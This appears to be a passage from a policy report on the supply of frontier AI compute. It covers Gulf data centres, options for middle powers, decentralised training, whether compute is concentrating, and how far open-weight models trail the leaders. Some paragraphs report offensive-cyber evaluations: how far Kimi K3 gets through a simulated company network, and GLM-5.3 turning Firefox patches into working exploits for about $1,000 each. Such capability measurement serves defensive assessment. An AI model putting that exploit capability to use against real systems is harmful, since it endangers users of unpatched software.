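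The same is true in Abu Dhabi on a larger scale. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate venture as the owner of the planned 1 GW cluster and OpenAI as its user. The cluster would add to OpenAI's training capacity, and the UAE would have the building, the electricity supply and some of the income.

The chips also need American export licences. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, if they met security and reporting conditions. That is about 89,000 H100e per company, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 33 days or 10^27 in eleven months. But G42's share is little more than a third of what the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could hold, so filling the buildings depends on further approvals for G42 or on chips that American companies bring in for themselves.

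A host government could still send in the police and take over a data centre. The chips would keep working, at least for a while, but the tenant could lock its software and withdraw its engineers, and American suppliers would stop sending spare parts and new chips. With its own skilled team, the government might complete one large training run before the hardware became outdated. It would then have no way to do another, so a state that wants a lasting AI programme has strong reasons not to seize the site.

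War is a further risk. In March 2026, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate as a target. Reuters has learned that the UAE now plans a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, in place of the single campus, but could not establish whether the new plan has final approval (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Spreading the chips out would make them harder to destroy, but also harder to use for one training run. It would affect inference much less, because separate sites can serve different users.

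Money may limit Saudi Arabia sooner than licences do. The Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية reports in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) that Humain plans more than 6 GW of data centre capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion. At Memphis prices, $2.5 billion pays for about 70,000 H100e, while 6 GW of GB200s would equal about 7 million.

### What a middle power should aim for

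In debates about AI, a middle power is roughly a state with money and technical skill but no frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) is stricter, requiring that no developer headquartered in the state has trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations, according to published outside estimates. Hosting someone else's chips does not count, so Stargate UAE would not change the UAE's status.

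The argument for a country to train its own frontier model became stronger in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning. Frontier models are becoming useful for finding and repairing weaknesses in computer systems, so a country that could suddenly lose access to them faces a security risk.

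But a domestic frontier model is a very expensive solution. A computing system as large as the leading ones costs $35 billion or more, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. If a state paid only once, rivals would overtake its model within a year or two. The state would also still depend on American chips, so Washington could block its next computing system instead of its access to the next model. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only a handful of states can keep pace with the leaders.

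A run at a fixed scale is a more modest aim. Renting enough computing for 10^26 FLOP costs about $175 million, and JUPITER could do the work in four months. The state would get a model that nobody could withdraw, better coverage of its own languages and a team with experience of large runs. However, the model would have to compete with free ones. Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, which probably took around 10^25 FLOP to train. Unless a national model of that size is better than Kimi K3 at something the country needs, the state will have paid mainly to train its engineers. That may still be worth the money, because engineers who have done a large run are scarce.

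*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) argues that Indian public bodies should define each task first, ask whether it needs AI at all, and then choose the smallest model that does it reliably, rather than copy the American and Chinese programmes or simply adapt foreign products. It considers a country sovereign if that country can specify, inspect, run and change the systems it uses. This approach suits most public services well, but it is less useful for security, because defending a network against the best models may require a model of similar strength.

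Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several cheaper protections. A state would negotiate guarantees of access, run models on chips at home, keep open-weight models in reserve, share capacity with its neighbours and maintain ordinary computer security. They cite British and American government tests of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. In a harder test on 41 software weaknesses, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged about 20. An open model is therefore a useful fallback but less capable than the best models, and relying on a Chinese one could cause political problems.

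For most middle powers, assured access and enough chips for inference look like the best use of money. A guarantee from a foreign government can fail, as the June order showed, but foreign chip supplies can fail too. A 10^26 FLOP training run makes more sense for the EU, which already owns a suitable machine, than for a country that would have to rent one.

### Pooling national machines and home computers

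Pooling lets countries share the cost of a training run that none would pay for alone. Buying 200,000 H100e at $35,000 each would cost $7 billion, or $1.4 billion for each of five countries. EuroHPC already works this way for supercomputers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) also cites BigScience, an international group of researchers who trained open models on public supercomputers. Their largest model, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters and was trained on about 366 billion tokens, which comes to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in the same year, took about 50 times as much compute.

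Joining existing machines would not produce a frontier run either. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) puts Alps at about 43% of JUPITER's speed on the same benchmark, so Alps should have about 10,000 chips. JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI together would need 73 days for 10^26 FLOP and two years for 10^27, even if they worked together as well as a single machine. A joint project aiming for the record would have to build a new site.

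Another proposal is to train over the internet on chips that belong to many small owners. But home connections are thousands of times slower than the links in a data centre, and ordinary training adjusts each part of the model using information from every later part about how its output affected them. Each participant could instead train a full copy of the model and exchange updates only occasionally, but would then need enough memory for the whole model.

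*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes avoiding this by dividing the model into blocks that learn separately. Each block learns to recover the right answer from a noisy version of it, so it needs no signal from the other blocks. On a small collection of Wikipedia text, the method did nearly as well as normal training. In a simulation of slow connections, its performance barely dropped when 86% of updates arrived in time, but was clearly worse when only 22% did. The models were tiny, and nobody has shown that the method works at a large scale.

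Completed training runs over the internet are still much smaller than frontier runs. One of the best known, INTELLECT-1 from the company Prime Intellect, trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in 2024. That took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 20,000 times less than the central estimate for the largest run of 2026. It would have had to be more than 150 times larger to reach the EU's threshold. Many of the participants in INTELLECT-1 used data-centre chips, so its success doesn't show that home computers could do the same work.

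## Whether frontier training capacity is concentrating or spreading

The computing power for the largest training runs is becoming more concentrated. Five companies own a growing share of the world's AI chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. Meanwhile, the cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling, so more organisations can train models that only the leaders could have trained a year or two earlier.

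### Ownership

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 63% of all AI computing power sold by the first quarter of 2024 and 71% by the last quarter of 2025. A shorter Epoch AI note reports a rise from about 60% to about two-thirds. Both use the same dataset, but the note dates from the dataset's launch, so later revisions and rounding probably explain the difference. Both show a rise of seven or eight percentage points in under two years. Neither covers every owner.

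Owners outside the five hyperscalers still gained a lot of chips. If the world's stock grew steadily during 2024, about 2.3 million H100e had been sold by the end of March that year, and these other owners had about 850,000 of them. By the end of 2025 they had 5.8 million, nearly seven times as many, while the hyperscalers' total had grown about tenfold.

Ownership of AI chips can also become less concentrated while their use becomes more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes AI XPV Platform, a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. This will reduce the share of chips that hyperscalers own and increase the share that Anthropic uses.

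### Use

Epoch AI's median estimates for the five frontier developers add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was 38% of the chips in operation if installation takes one quarter, or 51% if it takes two. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting those chips could add about five percentage points to the five developers' share.

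The rest of the world's chips probably serve smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as image generation, robotics and recommender systems.

The evidence that use of computing power is concentrating comes mainly from two companies. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's total tripled, and Anthropic's was probably growing even faster. Epoch AI doesn't know enough about Google DeepMind or Meta's laboratory to measure their growth. Data centres show no clear trend, since the largest site has held between 1% and 3% of the world's chips since 2024. Which site is largest has also changed several times, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic's campus in Indiana, a Microsoft site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus among those that have ranked first.

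### How quickly two companies could use up the headroom

A company can outgrow the world's stock of chips only until it uses nearly all of them. Epoch AI illustrates this with two companies that together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

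The share doubles from 20% to 40% in 2.4 years and reaches 84% after five years. Epoch AI rounds these figures to 2.5 years and 80%. The share would reach 100% after 5.6 years, so growth at these rates has to end by then.

The result depends heavily on the two growth rates. The table starts from 20% each time.

| Two companies' growth per year | World's growth per year | Time for their share to double | Time to reach 80% |
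|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold (Epoch AI's illustration) | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.8 years | 9.7 years |
| 2.6-fold | 2.6-fold | Never | Never |

The world's stock of computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, slightly more slowly than in the illustration. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If each dollar bought as much computing power as it did a year earlier, OpenAI's share of the stock would be growing slowly and Anthropic's quickly.

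The price of computing could change this in either direction. The amount of compute a dollar buys has been rising by about 30% a year, which would turn OpenAI's threefold growth in spending into 3.9-fold growth in computing power. But rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. If OpenAI had paid the higher price for everything, its computing power would have grown only 2.3-fold, less than the world's. Long contracts protect it from most of that increase.

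Forecasts of capacity are similar. Epoch AI expects OpenAI to have about 7 million H100e at the end of 2026. Anthropic probably used no more than 2.4 million in the third quarter, but would reach 4.8 million in December if its computing power quadrupled over the year. If the operating stock grows 2.6-fold to about 42 million, the two companies will together use between 23% and 28% of it, up from 18% a year earlier. Epoch AI's illustration would put their combined share at 24%.

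### Chip output, rivals and finance

Once the two companies use most of the world's chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip makers' output. Fourfold annual growth would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI estimates that this spending will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world economic output. At that rate of growth, starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or 7–8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

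Rivals would probably keep the two companies' share well below 80%. Google and Meta owned 36% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. If Google rented out half of its chips and Meta none, they would keep 24% of the world's chips, leaving at most 76% for everyone else. Much of that is already committed to other customers under long contracts. SpaceX's leases to Anthropic show that a rival will sometimes lease out its chips, but Google and Meta earn far more from their own products than SpaceX did from Grok.

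Money looks like less of an obstacle in the short term. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic can also borrow. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion building programme, and Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing that programme.

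About $34.5 billion of that debt pays for the TPU systems. Broadcom, which supplies them, has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the lenders with this protection receive 5.75% interest, while those without it receive 8.5%. The rates differ partly because the protected lenders are also repaid first. Google gives similar support for another $15.2 billion of debt, which pays for five data centres.

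Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. But debt guaranteed by suppliers helps the largest developers most, because a supplier has little reason to guarantee the debts of a small customer. It also depends on investors' willingness to keep lending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they too will have to borrow more or draw on savings.

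OpenAI and Anthropic will therefore probably go on gaining share for another two or three years, and more slowly after that.

### The falling price of a given capability

The argument that frontier training capacity is spreading starts with how quickly the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls. Training a program to recognise objects in photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to hardware that performs more operations per dollar and algorithms that achieve more with each operation.

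They distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Large developers benefit from the performance effect as much as small ones do, so large developers usually reach new capabilities first, even while older capabilities spread.

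At recent rates, algorithms become three times as efficient each year and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute, so the cost of a fixed result falls by about three-quarters a year. The table compares a follower that always spends $50 million on a run with a leader that starts at $1 billion. It shows what each year's run would have cost with the hardware and algorithms of year 0. In the last column, the leader's spending grows 3.7-fold a year, enough for the compute used in its runs to grow fivefold.

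| Year | Follower, constant spending | Leader, constant spending | Leader, growing spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.05 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $0.2 billion | $4 billion | $15 billion |
| 2 | $0.8 billion | $16 billion | $225 billion |
| 3 | $3.3 billion | $66 billion | $3,400 billion |

The follower can match the leader's original model after a little over two years. But in year 2 the leader still has 20 times the follower's compute if the leader's spending stayed constant, and about 270 times if it grew. Better efficiency gives more developers access to old capabilities without reducing the leader's advantage in compute.

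Pilz and colleagues describe an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, where more computing power does little for a developer that has nearly reached it. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so small developers caught up long ago. In other areas, such as trading, a slightly better model may win most of the rewards. An early leader may also keep its customers after others have caught up technically.

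### Whether a gap in compute remains a gap in ability

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that each further increase in compute improves a model less, so even companies that scale up much faster than others would eventually have little advantage. They expect most of AI to resemble digit recognition in this respect.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), the same three researchers and two colleagues later found that whether the gap closes depends on how ability is measured. They prove that it always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally persists unless the measure rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

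Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. Under a standard scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, so the follower's model makes about 1.4 times as many errors as the leader's. If the leader's model fails at 1% of the steps in a task, the follower's fails at 1.4%, and the two would get nearly the same score on a short test. But the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate, so the leader's model can do tasks about 1.4 times as long. That ratio stays the same as both models improve if the leader keeps ten times the follower's compute, and it grows if the leader increases its compute faster than the follower.

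Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a bigger computer makes no difference against human players. It can still make a difference against another computer.

The proof concerns the long run, and Fogelson and colleagues point out that a gap can widen for years before it closes. They also note that their basic model assumes every developer benefits from the same algorithmic improvements. Followers would catch up more slowly if the leaders kept their best methods secret.

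### How much of the lead comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined whether leading developers owe their position to compute or to methods that others lack. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated by regression how scores varied with compute, release date and developer, and treated the remaining differences as specific to each model.

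Compute explained only about a third of the differences in performance across all 809 models, but it accounted for 80–90% of performance for the best models. Algorithmic progress shared by the whole field made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024, a roughly threefold gain each year. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers did. Within companies, models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

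The same data also support the view that capacity is spreading. The compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold during the period among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

The 80–90% figure is probably too high for the models of 2026. Mertens and colleagues found that compute alone could explain the entire rise in the top score from Meta's Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. But the dataset lists GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, 20 times the estimate based on OpenAI's hardware. With the lower estimate, compute would explain about three-quarters of the rise in their regression. Compute remained the most important factor when they repeated the analysis without the least reliable estimates. But they also left out reasoning models, which use one of the most effective recent methods for saving pretraining compute.

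### Innovation, imitation and distillation

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. MiniMax and Z.ai are in roughly this position, as together they spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025.

Smaller developers could try to invent better methods. A shortage of chips encourages efficiency, and a risky idea costs less to try on a small run. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and the leading developers have more. They also pay junior researchers more. Those at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI produced many of the most important advances, including the Transformer (the design behind most language models) and reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect smaller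 developers to innovate faster.

**Copying the leaders' methods** is cheaper than inventing new ones. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. However, a follower still needs time to work out the method and train its own model, while the leader continues to improve. Leaders can also copy others, especially developers that publish their work.

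Distillation probably helps followers most, because someone else has paid to develop the model they learn from. It works less well for very small models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do worse on tasks outside the usual tests, and leaders can keep their best models private. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

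### Why open-weight models are only months behind

Most estimates put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leaders, even though they mostly come from developers with far less compute. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how much earlier a closed model had reached an open model's score on an index of general ability. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests, eight of which keep their questions private. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) covers the UK AI Security Institute's analysis of models' hacking ability. Mozilla, which advocates for open models, gives an estimate in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The table adds several estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

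| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
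| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

A comparison of three recent models is strong evidence that training compute alone doesn't determine a model's general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026 and trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 150 and took about 11 times as much compute, according to a speculative estimate. Grok 4 scored 147 and took 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. The differences in score are well within the margins of error.

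General progress in algorithms explains little of this. At threefold a year, it would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.7 between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. Unless the GPT-5 estimate is too high, Moonshot must have reduced it by nearly another factor of seven by other means. Distillation and good engineering could plausibly account for that. The difference from Grok 4 probably has more to do with xAI's inefficient use of compute than with Moonshot's efficiency.

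The compute gap is also smaller between the models people use than between the largest training runs. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Kimi K3 probably took 0.9–2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a Claude model just below 10^26 would have taken 4 to 11 times as much. Epoch AI thinks a follower might make up a gap of roughly that size through distillation.

The lag may be longer than the public scores suggest. It is about twice as long on private tests, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public ones. Raschka notes that leading companies may also reach a given score months before they release a model. Compute isn't the only cause of the lag. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind in December 2026, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's best model, although Amazon owns far more chips.

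A short lag also doesn't mean followers could take the lead. Epoch AI finds that every model to lead its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Followers that learn from the leaders' models can do so only after the leaders build them. Anyone can download and use Kimi K3, but they would still need the chips to train its successor.

### When both claims are true

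Computing power can concentrate and spread at the same time because the total is growing so quickly. In Epoch AI's illustration, everyone except the two leading companies starts with 80% of the world's computing power. After five years their share has fallen to 16%, but the total is 243 times as large, so they have about 48 times as much computing power as they started with. The two leaders have about 1,000 times as much as they started with.

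The number of organisations that can train at 10^26 FLOP would therefore probably rise for most of those five years. If the largest run grew in line with the leaders' computing power, fewer and fewer other organisations could match it. Both claims are true as long as computing power outside the leading companies grows, but more slowly than the largest run.

Spreading would eventually stop if the leaders kept gaining share. In the illustration, everyone else's computing power starts to shrink once the two companies have about 79% of the total, late in the fifth year. Better algorithms could still reduce the computing power needed for a given capability after that. Concentration would stop if the leaders ran out of money or room to scale up and the largest training run grew no faster than everyone else's computing power.

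Which trend matters more depends on the capability. Some kinds of harm require only a fixed level of skill, so the danger grows as more people get access to that skill. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A much better closed model doesn't make such an attack harder unless defenders use it to find and repair the weakness first. When attackers and defenders compete, the relative strength of their models also matters.

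Pilz and colleagues argue that when a leading developer discovers a dangerous capability, governments should use the time before it spreads to others to prepare defences. For hacking, the estimates of the open-weight lag suggest that governments would have about four to seven months. They would have longer if followers couldn't easily copy the capability, and less time if a leading developer released the model's weights.
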